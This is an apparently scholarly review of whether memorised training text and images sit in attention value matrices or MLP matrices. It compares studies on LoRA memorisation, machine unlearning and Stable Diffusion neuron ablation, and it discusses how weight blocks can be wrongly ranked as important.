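In an invented example, an attention head is at the word "ninth" in the sentence "The brass otter sleeps under the ninth bridge". It attends to only two earlier words, "otter" with a score of 4 and "the" with a score of 0. Copying from "otter" adds 1 to the output, and copying from "the" adds nothing. The table shows the output after shrinking either W_V or W_Q by a given percentage.

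| Reduction | Output after shrinking W_V | Output after shrinking W_Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Shrinking W_V reduces the head's output proportionally. Shrinking W_Q has little effect at first, and even removing it leaves half the output, because the head then divides its attention equally between the two words.

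This flat start can distort gradient rankings. A small change in the score of "otter" changes its share by A(1 − A) times as much, a factor of only 0.018 here. W_Q and W_K therefore tend to have small gradients in a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, even if recall depends on the head attending to that token. A gradient ranking could put W_V first for this reason alone.

The argument is about how easy a matrix is to edit and has little bearing on where a model stores a passage. Training adjusts all the matrices together and does not need their effects to be linear. It could store part of what recall requires in W_Q and W_K, for instance by making "ninth" attend to "otter". Under the formula, changing only W_Q and W_K can reweight the vectors that W_V and W_O already produce but cannot make the head write anything else. Reweighting may still be enough to start a recitation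 if later layers can supply the words.

Linearity doesn't single out W_V either. In a gated MLP, which computes W_down (f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), the output is also linear in W_down and in W_up when the other matrices stay fixed. Only W_gate acts through the non-linear function f. Linearity therefore distinguishes W_V, W_O, W_up and W_down from W_Q, W_K and W_gate.

Some editing methods already use this property in MLPs. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) treat the last MLP matrix as a table that maps inputs to outputs. To remove a memorised email address, they first find a final vector that makes the model write a harmless placeholder instead. They then solve a least-squares problem for the change to each layer's last MLP matrix, without retraining the model. In some configurations, this reduced the success of their extraction attacks to zero.

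The argument from linearity is also weaker in shallow layers. A change to W_V has a linear effect only on the attention output of its own layer. In layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M, the effect then passes through that layer's MLP and ten more layers, each with a softmax and a non-linear function. If a predictable edit were the goal, a late value matrix would be a better choice than an early one.

### Adding small adapters to one type of matrix

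The best evidence that W_V matters more comes from fine-tuning. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on medical text, varied which attention matrices could change, and compared how much the model memorised.

The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BC

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and C is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million. Savine added adapters in all 32 layers, which makes 262,144 trainable numbers at rank 1, or about 0.004% of the model's size.

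The training data were about 3,000 short texts, averaging 36 tokens each, from PHEE, a public collection of reports on the effects of medicines. After fine-tuning the model for three passes through the data, Savine tested whether an attacker could distinguish these texts from about 1,000 similar ones the model had not seen. For each text, the attack divides its probability under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned one. A low ratio suggests that the text was in the training set.

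The scores below are the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be from the training data than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Matrices with adapters | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| W_K | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| W_V | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
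| W_O | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| W_Q and W_K | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

W_V came first at every rank. At rank 1, it scored slightly higher than W_Q and W_K together at rank 4, with one eighth as many trainable numbers. Its lead over W_O is small but consistent. The reported uncertainty of only 0.01 or 0.02 per score reflects the number of texts in the test, not how much the scores might vary if Savine repeated the training.

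The adapters may not have learned the data equally well, which weakens the comparison. An adapter that fits the medical texts better overall will also tend to make the training texts easier to distinguish. Savine notes a similar pattern in the original LoRA paper, where GPT-3 scored higher at writing database queries with adapters on W_V (73.0) or W_O (73.2) than with adapters on W_Q (70.4) or W_K (70.0). The matrices that memorise most may therefore just be those that learn most from a given amount of training. A fairer test would train each adapter until the models performed equally well on unseen medical text, then compare memorisation.

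The attack also measures something weaker than recitation, because a model can give a training text a higher probability than before without being able to reproduce it. Savine ran a recitation test, but did not use it to compare matrices. In one run, Savine trained only a rank-1 adapter on W_O, using data that contained 16 copies of a sentence about two cases of serotonin syndrome. At a low sampling temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely, the model completed the second half of the sentence exactly. Memorising that sentence therefore did not require changing W_V.

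Savine did not put adapters on the MLP matrices or vary the depth. The results are evidence that W_V matters more than W_Q and W_K, at least for text learned in fine-tuning, but they don't show how W_V compares with most of the model's weights. They also show where a model can memorise when everything else is frozen, which may differ from where it would memorise if every matrix could change.

A second LoRA study seems to favour the MLPs, but its wording leaves this uncertain. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, put adapters on Llama-2 7B's "attention layer", its "projection layer" or both. They tested the models on Wikipedia text and on WebNLG, a dataset of sentences written from structured facts. These are the AUC scores for an attack based on the model's loss:

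| Adapter placement | Wikipedia text | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.552 | 0.727 |
| Projection | 0.579 | 0.778 |
| Both | 0.616 | 0.804 |

Three other attacks gave the same order on both datasets. Hou and colleagues don't define the projection layer. They connect the result to earlier work on MLPs, which suggests that they mean the MLP matrices, but many programmers call W_O the output projection. Their attention setting leaves out W_V and adapts only W_Q and W_K, the two matrices that did worst in Savine's experiment. If "projection" means W_O, the result therefore agrees with Savine's.

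The scores also vary for reasons other than placement. Hou and colleagues describe the attention setting as the one they used earlier in the paper, where the same attack scored 0.787 on Wikipedia text and 0.852 on WebNLG. The two sets of Wikipedia results differ by 0.235, almost nine times the 0.027 gap between attention and projection. Different training lengths could explain this difference, but it still makes the smaller gap hard to rely on.

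### Removing a memory from W_Q, W_K and the gate

*AI Engram* (2026) most directly challenges the focus on W_V. Kwon, Kim and colleagues edited Llama-3.2-1B to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU, and found that W_Q, W_K and the MLP gate were the most important matrices to edit.

Their method doesn't use gradients. It runs the model on the forget set and the retain set and records the inputs that reach each matrix. It then calculates the part of the matrix that responds mainly to the forget set:

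W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ summarise how strongly the forget-set and retain-set inputs vary in each direction, and † denotes a generalised inverse. If the forget set has a strength of 9 in some direction and the retain set has a strength of 1, the formula picks out 90% of the matrix's response in that direction. The edited matrix is W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Kwon and colleagues measured the size of W⁺ relative to W for every matrix in the model. It was largest for W_Q, W_K and the gate. These are the matrices that act through a non-linear function, so the result is evidence against the idea that the linear ones matter most.

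W_Q, W_K and W_V in the same layer receive the same input, so the formula applies the same filter to each of them. A larger relative value for W_Q than for W_V means that more of W_Q's response lies in directions that the forget set uses, not that the text is stored there. Removing that response from W_Q and W_K pushes the attention scores for forget-set inputs towards zero, which spreads the head's attention more evenly. The head might then fail to find a cue even if the memory were stored elsewhere.

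The researchers edited different sets of matrices to check whether the large values mattered. The overall score combines forgetting, utility and privacy, and higher is better for all of these. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that match the original answers, rescaled so that the original model scores 1 and a model retrained without the forgotten authors scores 0.

| Matrices edited | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorisation (lower is better) |
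|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| W_Q, W_K and gate | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.076 |
| W_Q and W_K | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.554 |
| All except W_Q, W_K and gate | 0.238 | 0.663 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.505 |

Editing only W_Q, W_K and the gate worked as well overall as editing everything. Leaving them out reduced the overall score to 0.238, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that unlearning then failed completely.

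That conclusion is too strong for exact recall. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one low value can pull it down sharply, and here the low value is privacy. Exact memorisation, the measure closest to recitation, still fell by about half when the edit included W_V but left out W_Q, W_K and the gate. It fell slightly less when the edit changed only W_Q and W_K, and that edit did far more damage to utility. The gate seems to account for much of the success of the group that contains it, but the researchers did not test either the gate or W_V alone.

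Another problem is that the runs differed in the strength of the edits as well as in the matrices edited. The results for editing all the matrices match those of a version of the method that sets α according to the relative size of W⁺, so that W_Q, W_K and the gate get the strongest edits. If the other runs kept those values of α, the group containing W_V got a weaker edit. If the researchers recalculated α for each group, the strengths differed in some other way. Such a difference might explain why adding the gate to W_Q and W_K raised utility from 0.590 to 0.928, when editing more weights would normally do more damage.

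The experiment also doesn't show where training wrote the information, because the formula uses the model's final weights, which combine pretraining and fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they identify a separable function in the finished model, not the changes that training made. When they applied the formula to the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights instead, the overall score dropped to 0.446. They attribute the drop to errors that build up from layer to layer, so it isn't evidence about where the memory is located either.

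### Comparing matrices under a limit on damage

Sondej, Yang and colleagues included both W_V and the MLP matrices in a comparison in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025). They wanted forgetting that would survive retraining, so they measured the loss on the forget set after a fixed period of relearning. They rejected any run that raised the loss on the retain set by more than 0.05, so methods that forget by damaging the whole model gained no advantage.

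Their unlearning method, MUDMAN, has three main parts:

- It trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the unlearning gradients from that copy, so that the knowledge stays active while the method removes it.
- It changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient has the same sign as the retain-set gradient, which should prevent an update from damaging other abilities.
- It rescales the unlearning gradients so that they don't shrink as training continues.

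The models were Pythia (14 million parameters), SmolLM (135 million) and Llama-3.2-1B. The forget sets in the main experiments contained Python code or texts on molecular biology.

The gate was the most effective matrix to update in the two models that have one. In Pythia, whose older kind of MLP has no gate, the most effective was the first MLP matrix. Sondej and colleagues call these matrices the first layers of the MLPs, meaning the first matrix within each MLP, at every depth, so the finding is not about shallow layers.

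W_V, W_O and the up matrix were the next most promising candidates. Updating W_Q, W_K or the down matrix damaged other abilities so much that the researchers recommend against updating those matrices. This agrees with Savine's result that W_V is a better place than W_Q or W_K, but here an MLP matrix ranked ahead of W_V. Pythia stores W_Q, W_K and W_V as a single matrix, so only the other two models could provide evidence on W_V alone.

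Linearity can't explain this order. The gate and W_Q are both on the non-linear side, yet one was the best target and the other among the worst. The down matrix is linear, but it also did badly.

Sondej and colleagues propose a different explanation. The gate can switch off an MLP neuron, and an inactive neuron passes back almost no gradient, so it is hard to switch back on by retraining. If this is right, editing the gate succeeds because the edit is durable, not because of how much knowledge the gate contains. W_V might do better in a test of immediate forgetting alone. The forget sets also tested general coding skill and biological knowledge, which might depend on different weights than the wording of a particular passage does.

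### MLPs and attention in the first six layers

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, address recitation more directly. SemEval is a series of language-processing competitions, and Task 4 asked teams to remove selected documents and personal details from versions of OLMo, an open model. The organisers had fine-tuned the models to memorise both the material to forget and the material to keep.

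Agrawal and Huang first ran causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Fang and colleagues also used, on 125 questions about personal details such as email addresses. Layers 0 to 5 had the largest effect. Agrawal and Huang then trained different parts of those six of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers for eight passes through the data.

In the table, "recitation" is the overlap between the model's continuation and the original text, and "answers" is the share of questions the model answered exactly. Before unlearning, the model scored about 0.51 on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

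| Part trained in layers 0–5 | Forget set: recitation | Forget set: answers | Retain set: recitation | Retain set: answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.472 |
| MLPs | 0.467 | 0.292 | 0.952 | 0.839 | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.896 | 0.946 | 0.410 |

Agrawal and Huang conclude that the MLPs are the better target, which is clearly true for answering questions about the forget set. The advantage is much smaller for recitation (0.467 compared with 0.542), so evidence about facts may not transfer to memorised passages. Training the MLPs also made the model lose more of the answers it was supposed to keep.

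Training attention and the MLPs together reduced recitation far more than training either one alone. Attention and the MLPs may each contribute to recall, or having more trainable weights may make forgetting easier. Because the experiment treated all four attention matrices as a group, we can't tell from it whether W_V is an effective target and W_Q and W_K are poor ones.

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP blocks by calculating how much each block's addition to the residual stream pointed in the direction of the model's final vector. They used memorised passages that end in an email address. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, attention and the MLPs contributed about equally in the first 20 layers, and the MLPs contributed more in the later layers.

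This material is closer to verbatim memory than a set of factual questions is. The larger GPT-J model reproduced 537 email addresses when given the 200 tokens that preceded each one in the training data. Prompts that asked for an address by name recovered at most 68 with the same decoding rule. But the contribution measure doesn't compare memorised text with ordinary text, and the upper MLPs may contribute more to the final vector whatever the model is writing. A head could also make a small direct contribution and still be essential, because a later MLP depends on the cue it supplies.

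### Which matrices do the selection rules pick?

Results for two of the methods that select individual weights are also broken down by matrix type. Anjarlekar and Pombra counted the weights that GRIN selected in Llama-2 7B for the TOFU task. They found that GRIN selected more from the MLPs, especially the up and gate matrices, and suggest that those matrices do more to store and reproduce memorised content.

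WAGLE reports a similar count for the chat version of the same model, also on TOFU. The method selected a higher share of the weights in W_V, W_O and the MLPs than in W_Q and W_K. Since it selected 80% of all weights, the count mainly shows which ones it left out.

GRIN divides the forget gradient by the retain gradient, while WAGLE's score on this task depends mostly on their product. Both favour the MLPs despite this difference, so that result is less likely to come from one particular formula. W_V's high share is less convincing because it stands out only in WAGLE's breakdown. The softmax might also explain it, since heads that attend almost entirely to one token tend to have small W_Q and W_K gradients on both the forget and retain sets, and multiplying two small gradients gives an even smaller score.

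Neither count shows what would happen if a developer updated only one type of matrix. A rule can select many MLP weights because their gradients score well, even if updating W_V alone would remove the text with less damage.

### The results together

| Study | Model | Data | What the researchers did | Matrices that came out ahead | W_V tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savine | Llama-2 7B | Medical texts | Added adapters to attention matrices | W_V, then W_O | Yes, but not against the MLPs |
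| Hou and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Wikipedia text and WebNLG | Added adapters to "attention" or "projection" layers | "Projection" | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | TOFU | Subtracted the response to the forget set | W_Q, W_K and gate together | No |
| Sondej and colleagues | Pythia 14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B | Python code and biology texts | Unlearned, then retrained | Gate, or first MLP matrix | Yes, except in Pythia |
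| Agrawal and Huang | OLMo 7B | Synthetic and real documents, personal details | Trained parts of layers 0–5 | MLPs over attention, both together best | No |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Memorised email addresses | Measured contributions to the final vector | MLPs in the upper layers | No |
| Anjarlekar and Pombra | Llama-2 7B | TOFU | Counted selected weights | Up and gate | No, only counted |
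| WAGLE | Llama-2 7B chat | TOFU | Counted selected weights | W_V, W_O and the MLPs | No, only counted |

Only two of these studies tested W_V by itself, and both found it a better choice than W_Q or W_K. Of the two, only Sondej and colleagues also compared it with individual MLP matrices, and they found that the gate matrix did better. MLPs also did better than attention in several other rows, but this may be partly because they usually have more weights.

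Savine used adapters to measure how well a matrix can absorb new text, while Sondej and colleagues used unlearning to measure how well changing a matrix can suppress something the model has already learned. A matrix could be good at the first and poor at the second. For example, fine-tuning might easily add a passage to W_V, while a passage from pretraining depends on many matrices that could all change when the model learned it.

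None of the studies in the table tests the claim about shallow value matrices directly, which would require comparing individual matrix types at different depths on recited text. WAGLE's counts come closest. They show a high share of selected weights in W_V and, in a separate count by layer, in the early and middle layers. But the two counts don't establish that the share is high in early value matrices, because the weights selected in early layers could be mostly MLP weights, and the selected W_V weights could be mostly in later layers. A direct test would update one matrix in one layer at a time, covering W_V and the other matrices, and compare how much recitation each update removes for the same loss of performance on ordinary text.

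## Do image generators memorise in their attention value layers?

Researchers have tested value layers more directly in image generators than in language models. In Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, switching off a handful of neurons in these layers usually stops the model from copying a training image when it receives the image's original caption. But researchers later recovered nearly all of those images by giving the altered model different inputs, so the neurons seem to control access to the images rather than store them.

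### How the prompt reaches the picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, it receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and these vectors steer every prediction through cross-attention:

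Q = z W_Q,  K = y W_K,  V = y W_V

Here z holds the features of the unfinished image and y holds the prompt's vectors, so the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the text. The rest works as in a language model, and each region of the image receives a mixture of the prompt's value vectors.

The network that predicts the noise has 16 cross-attention layers. Six are in the down-blocks, which shrink the image features; one is in the mid-block; and nine are in the up-blocks, which enlarge them again. The prompt reaches the network only through these layers.

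Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same list of 500 captions that make it copy training images. For 112 of them, the copy is almost exact, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. For the other 388, the model reproduces a layout or an object but varies the details, which they call template memorisation. The usual measure of copying is a similarity score from a copy-detection network, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy.

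### Finding neurons with NeMo

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons behind each copied image. A neuron here is a single output of a value layer, computed from 768 weights.

Their method, NeMo, relies on the fact that a memorised caption pulls the model towards the same picture whatever noise it starts from. NeMo measures how similar the first denoising step is across ten random starts, and treats a caption as memorised if the similarity is above a threshold. It then selects neurons in three steps:

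1. It records how active each neuron normally is on captions the model has not memorised.
2. It switches off the neurons whose activity on the memorised caption is furthest from normal, and keeps adding more until the similarity falls below the threshold.
3. It switches the selected neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and discards any that the model can have back without starting to copy again.

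For verbatim copies, NeMo needed a median of four neurons, or about 3,000 weights in a network of roughly 800 million. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions. Template copies needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of these copies needed 50 or more. The table gives median results for the verbatim copies.

| Change | Similarity to the training image | Match between image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
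| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Switch off NeMo's neurons | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Switch off as many random neurons in the same layers | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Add four random tokens to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.30 |

This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary for copying, because the model stopped copying, its images still matched the prompts, and the same intervention on random neurons had almost no effect. But the last row shows that adding four random tokens to the prompt stops the copying just as well, without changing any weights. A large drop in copying can therefore mean only that the caption no longer triggers the memorised image.

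Some of the neurons also affect many images. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, account for 17% of the verbatim copies. A neuron with 768 weights could hardly contain the details of several different pictures, since even the model's compressed form of one picture has 16,384 numbers. These neurons more likely pass on a feature of the caption that other parts of the network use to reproduce the picture.

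### Why NeMo searched only the value layers

To decide where to search, Hintersdorf and colleagues set the output of one key or value layer at a time to zero. They did this for all 16 cross-attention layers, using 100 memorised captions and ten images per caption.

Among the value layers, the first down-block layer and the mid-block layer had the largest effects on copying, while the up-block layers had almost none. Intervening on two attention key layers in the down-blocks also reduced copying strongly, but the images often stopped matching the prompt or lost quality. The main search therefore covered only the seven value layers in the down-blocks and mid-block.

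The test is evidence that intervening in the value layers does little damage. It is weaker evidence about what copying depends on, because zeroing values and zeroing keys have different effects. Zeroing the values stops the layer from adding anything from the prompt, whereas zeroing the keys gives every token the same attention, so the layer still adds text features but mixes them indiscriminately. The key layers may carry information essential for both copying and ordinary images.

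The main search only covered neurons in those seven layers, so it could not show that memorisation is absent elsewhere. In a separate check, the researchers switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers, which process neighbouring parts of the image together. The model either kept copying or produced worse images. But even in the value layers, the selected neurons had behaved differently from random ones, so switching off random convolutional neurons is a poor test of whether a few particular ones matter.

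Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest that the value neurons trigger the copying and that other parts, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. This is narrower than their abstract's claim that single neurons are responsible for memorising particular training samples.

### Does switching off the neurons remove the image?

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the copied images were still in the model. Several of the researchers had also worked on NeMo. They kept the altered model's weights fixed and searched for other text vectors that would make it produce the image, by repeating the update

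y ← y − η ∇_y ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

Here x_t is the training image with noise ε added, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and η is the step size. Each update changes the text vectors y so that the model better predicts the noise added to this image. The vectors need not correspond to any real words. After 50 updates, the researchers generated ten images from new random noise and counted the training image as recovered if at least one was a copy.

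They also tested Wanda, a pruning method that zeroes weights in fully connected layers instead of value layers. The table gives the share of verbatim images that the model reproduced.

| Change to the model | With the original caption | With optimised text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda, 1% of weights in the target layers | 0% | 72% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights in the target layers | 0% | 1% |
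| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0% | 2% |

For NeMo, a single update recovered 73% of the images. Repeating NeMo did not prevent recovery either. Over five rounds, the researchers searched for new text vectors, switched off the neurons that NeMo linked to them and searched again, and each new search recovered at least 99% of the images. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, recovery similarly rose from 6% to 100% after NeMo.

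One objection is that the search could put the image into the text vectors, which contain 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed image. With 1,000 updates, the researchers could make the unaltered model reproduce any of 100 ordinary photographs it had not memorised.

The evidence therefore depends on how many updates the search needs for each image. Photographs the model had not memorised took about 500, and even images it had generated from ordinary captions took about 200, while memorised images often needed ten or fewer. With a limit of 50 updates, the search reproduced no more than 2% of the non-memorised images. This false-positive rate rises to 25% at 150 updates, but the difference in updates needed is large enough to show that the altered models had kept a great deal of information about the memorised images.

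Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local at all. They started 100 searches for one image from random text vectors, and all succeeded. The resulting vectors were far apart and produced activations that differed about as much as those for captions of different images. NeMo and Wanda also selected different weights for different vectors. NeMo's selections overlapped by about 60% in the first value layer and by more than 80% in the others, but the higher figure is inflated because the researchers counted a layer as a perfect match if NeMo selected nothing there.

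These results are good evidence that one image has many possible triggers, but weaker evidence that the image itself is stored throughout the network, because different triggers could all activate the same weights. The researchers compared activations only at the first denoising step, before most of the picture had formed, and compared selected weights only in the layers that NeMo and Wanda target. They accept that other components might show signs of local storage.

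Their fine-tuning result supports updating more of the weights. They trained all the weights so that the text vectors that had recovered a memorised image produced similar but different pictures. Afterwards, only one image, which was heavily duplicated, could still be recovered, and general image quality improved slightly. Training small low-rank adapters instead did not work. But full fine-tuning differs from NeMo in both how many weights it changes and how it changes them, so training only the value layers against the same vectors might still work.

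Wanda's 10% setting also removed nearly all the images, but image quality fell sharply. A standard measure of quality, where lower is better, rose from 16.9 at the 1% setting to 37.3. Removing enough weights to stop the search from finding the images also removed many that the model needed for other pictures.

### A few heads in the shallow layers

More recent work again points to a small part of cross-attention. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each head's attention with and without the prompt. Their score is

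S = 1 − cos(A_c, A_u)

where A_c and A_u are the head's attention shares with the prompt and with an empty one. For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers had unusually high scores. In each of those layers, the researchers then weakened the three highest-scoring heads, the three lowest or three at random. Weakening the highest-scoring heads reduced copying the most. Random heads had a moderate effect and the lowest-scoring heads almost none.

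Their full method removes the part of a head's output that is specific to the prompt. The table shows the effect of applying it to the top-scoring heads at different depths, averaged over all memorised captions.

| Layers changed | Version 1.4: similarity | Version 1.4: prompt match | Version 2.0: similarity | Version 2.0: prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
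| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |

Changing the first four layers clearly had the largest effect in both versions. In version 1.4, it reduced similarity by 0.354 and lowered prompt match by 0.042, while changing the last four layers reduced similarity by 0.116 with almost no loss of prompt match. The comparison between depths therefore does not control for loss of prompt match.

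Version 1.4 has only eight heads per layer, so changing "a few heads" means changing three of the eight, or more than a third, in each of the first four layers. These heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo selects. Three heads chosen at random would contain about 37.5% of them on average, so the two methods agree more than chance would predict, though less than the 61% alone suggests.

The experiment does not isolate the value layers. A head's output with the prompt differs from its output without it by

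H_c − H_u = (A_c − A_u) V_u + A_c (V_c − V_u)

The first term comes from a change in attention, which depends on the queries and keys, and the second from a change in the values. Lian and colleagues chose heads by their attention and then altered the combined output, so either term could account for the reduction in copying.

Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) showed in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that changing attention alone can be enough. They compared attention to the end-of-text token for a memorised caption, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated caption. For the memorised caption, this attention was highest in the mid-block, followed by the down-blocks, and stayed high throughout generation. For the other two, it faded quickly in those blocks.

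They then reduced the attention scores of tokens that attracted unusually high attention, but only in the down-blocks and mid-block. On the 72 captions with the clearest verbatim copying, average similarity fell from 0.875 to 0.109, while prompt match fell from 0.346 to 0.282. The value vectors did not change, since they depend only on the prompt and W_V. Intervening on the query-key side can therefore stop copying too, even though zeroing whole key layers had seemed too destructive.

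Zhao and colleagues also found limits to targeting a few heads. When they treated only the heads that focused most on the trigger token, similarity for verbatim copies fell no lower than about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they treated every head in the same blocks. For template copies, the number of heads mattered much less. This suggests that heads less focused on the trigger token can also help to trigger an exact copy. It does not refute Lian and colleagues' result, because the two groups selected heads by different rules and changed them in different ways.

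Both methods act while the model generates an image and leave its weights unchanged, so neither removes a memory. Evidence for newer models is also limited. Lian and colleagues tried the original 500 captions on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, and only 32 produced images with a similarity above even 0.30.

*TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) locates memorisation in the generated picture rather than in the network. It measures curvature, meaning how sharply the prompt's influence on the predicted noise changes as each part of the image changes. High curvature in the last two denoising steps marks the parts of the picture that the model has copied, such as a sofa in an otherwise new room. Maps of this curvature overlap closely with hand-drawn outlines of copied regions, but they are no evidence for or against memorisation in the value layers.

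### What this means for text models

In Stable Diffusion, all 16 value layers read the same encoded prompt and add it to the image's features. Switching off some of their neurons is therefore much like editing the prompt, so it is unsurprising that this can stop the model from copying a training image.

Unlike an image generator, a language model doesn't receive its prompt through separate attention layers. The prompt is already in the residual stream when the first layer begins, and the MLPs process it directly. After the first layer, W_V acts on vectors that earlier layers have changed. Value layers could therefore be a bottleneck for prompts in an image generator but not in a language model, so the image results can't show that W_V matters more than the MLP matrices for recited text.

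A few early heads matter for copying in Stable Diffusion, and one early head matters for recitation in small Pythia models. This agreement on shallow layers is suggestive at most, because in both cases the heads may detect the cue that starts the copying while other parts of the model supply the content.

The lesson from *Finding Dori* applies more directly, because it concerns what a test can establish. Even if changing a value matrix stops a language model from reciting a passage after its usual prefix, other inputs might still trigger the recitation. A search for such inputs would need a strict control, since a prompt can contain the missing words. Researchers would have to show that finding an input that produces the passage takes much less effort than finding one that produces comparable text the model has never seen.

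## What can make a block look important when it is not?

A weight block can rank first because of its size, its position in the network or the settings of the experiment, even if it has no special role in recall. Such errors may explain some of the disagreement over shallow value matrices, and most have a practical fix.

### The choice of statistic

A block has thousands or millions of gradients, and ranking blocks means reducing each block's gradients to one number. Suppose block A has 100 weights, one with a gradient of 10 and 99 with a gradient of zero. Block B has 1,400 weights, each with a gradient of 0.2.

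| Statistic | A | B | Higher | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gradient | 10 | 0.2 | A | Effect of changing the best single weight |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | B | Average effect of changing one weight |
| Length (L2 norm) | 10 | 7.5 | A | Effect of the best update of a fixed length |
| Sum of absolute gradients | 10 | 280 | B | Effect of changing every weight by the same small amount |

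Published rankings differ in this way. Stoehr and colleagues' GPT-Neo study uses the largest gradient, FOM-UL uses the length, and KUnBR uses the sum.

The right statistic for comparing blocks depends on the update that will follow. If a small update can have a total length of at most ρ, it can change the loss by at most about ρ‖g‖₂, where g is the block's gradient. If instead no weight can move by more than η, the maximum change is about η‖g‖₁. Adam's first step is of the second kind, so ‖g‖₁ predicts its effect better than ‖g‖₂ does. As a safeguard, researchers can check whether the other statistics rank the blocks in the same order.

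How researchers divide the model also affects some statistics. Cutting W_V into 12 head slices doesn't change its largest gradient, so the same type of matrix still ranks first by that measure. But the average slice has only a twelfth of the matrix's sum, which alone could put W_V below an undivided MLP matrix.

The order of operations also matters. If a weight has a gradient of 3 on one passage and −3 on another, averaging the gradients and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking the absolute values and then averaging gives 3.

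### Matrices of different sizes

In recent models, the value matrices are much smaller than the MLP matrices. Llama 3 8B has token vectors of 4,096 numbers, MLPs with 14,336 neurons, and 32 query heads that share 8 key and value heads (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each head in Llama 3.1 8B has a length of 128 (*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, 2025), so W_V produces 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. W_V has 4,096 × 1,024 weights, or about 4.2 million. Each MLP matrix has 4,096 × 14,336, or about 58.7 million, which is 14 times as many.

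Sharing also means that each slice of W_V in Llama 3.1 8B serves four query heads, whereas in GPT-Neo 125M it serves one. The gradient of a Llama slice is therefore the sum of four contributions, and changing the slice alters the output of all four heads.

Researchers often compare blocks by training LoRA adapters on them. An adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters, where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the matrix it modifies. Researchers can make the comparison "equal" in at least three ways, but each leaves a different imbalance.

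| Held equal | W_V | One MLP matrix | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of 1 | 5,120 trainable numbers | 18,432 trainable numbers | The MLP matrix has 3.6 times as many |
| 92,160 trainable numbers | Rank 18 | Rank 5 | W_V can change in more independent directions |
| Update length ρ | Typical change per weight of ρ/2,048 | Typical change per weight of ρ/7,663 | Each weight in W_V moves 3.7 times as far |

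If the individual weights in W_V and the MLP matrix are similar in size, updates of equal length also change W_V 3.7 times as much as the MLP matrix, relative to each matrix's norm.

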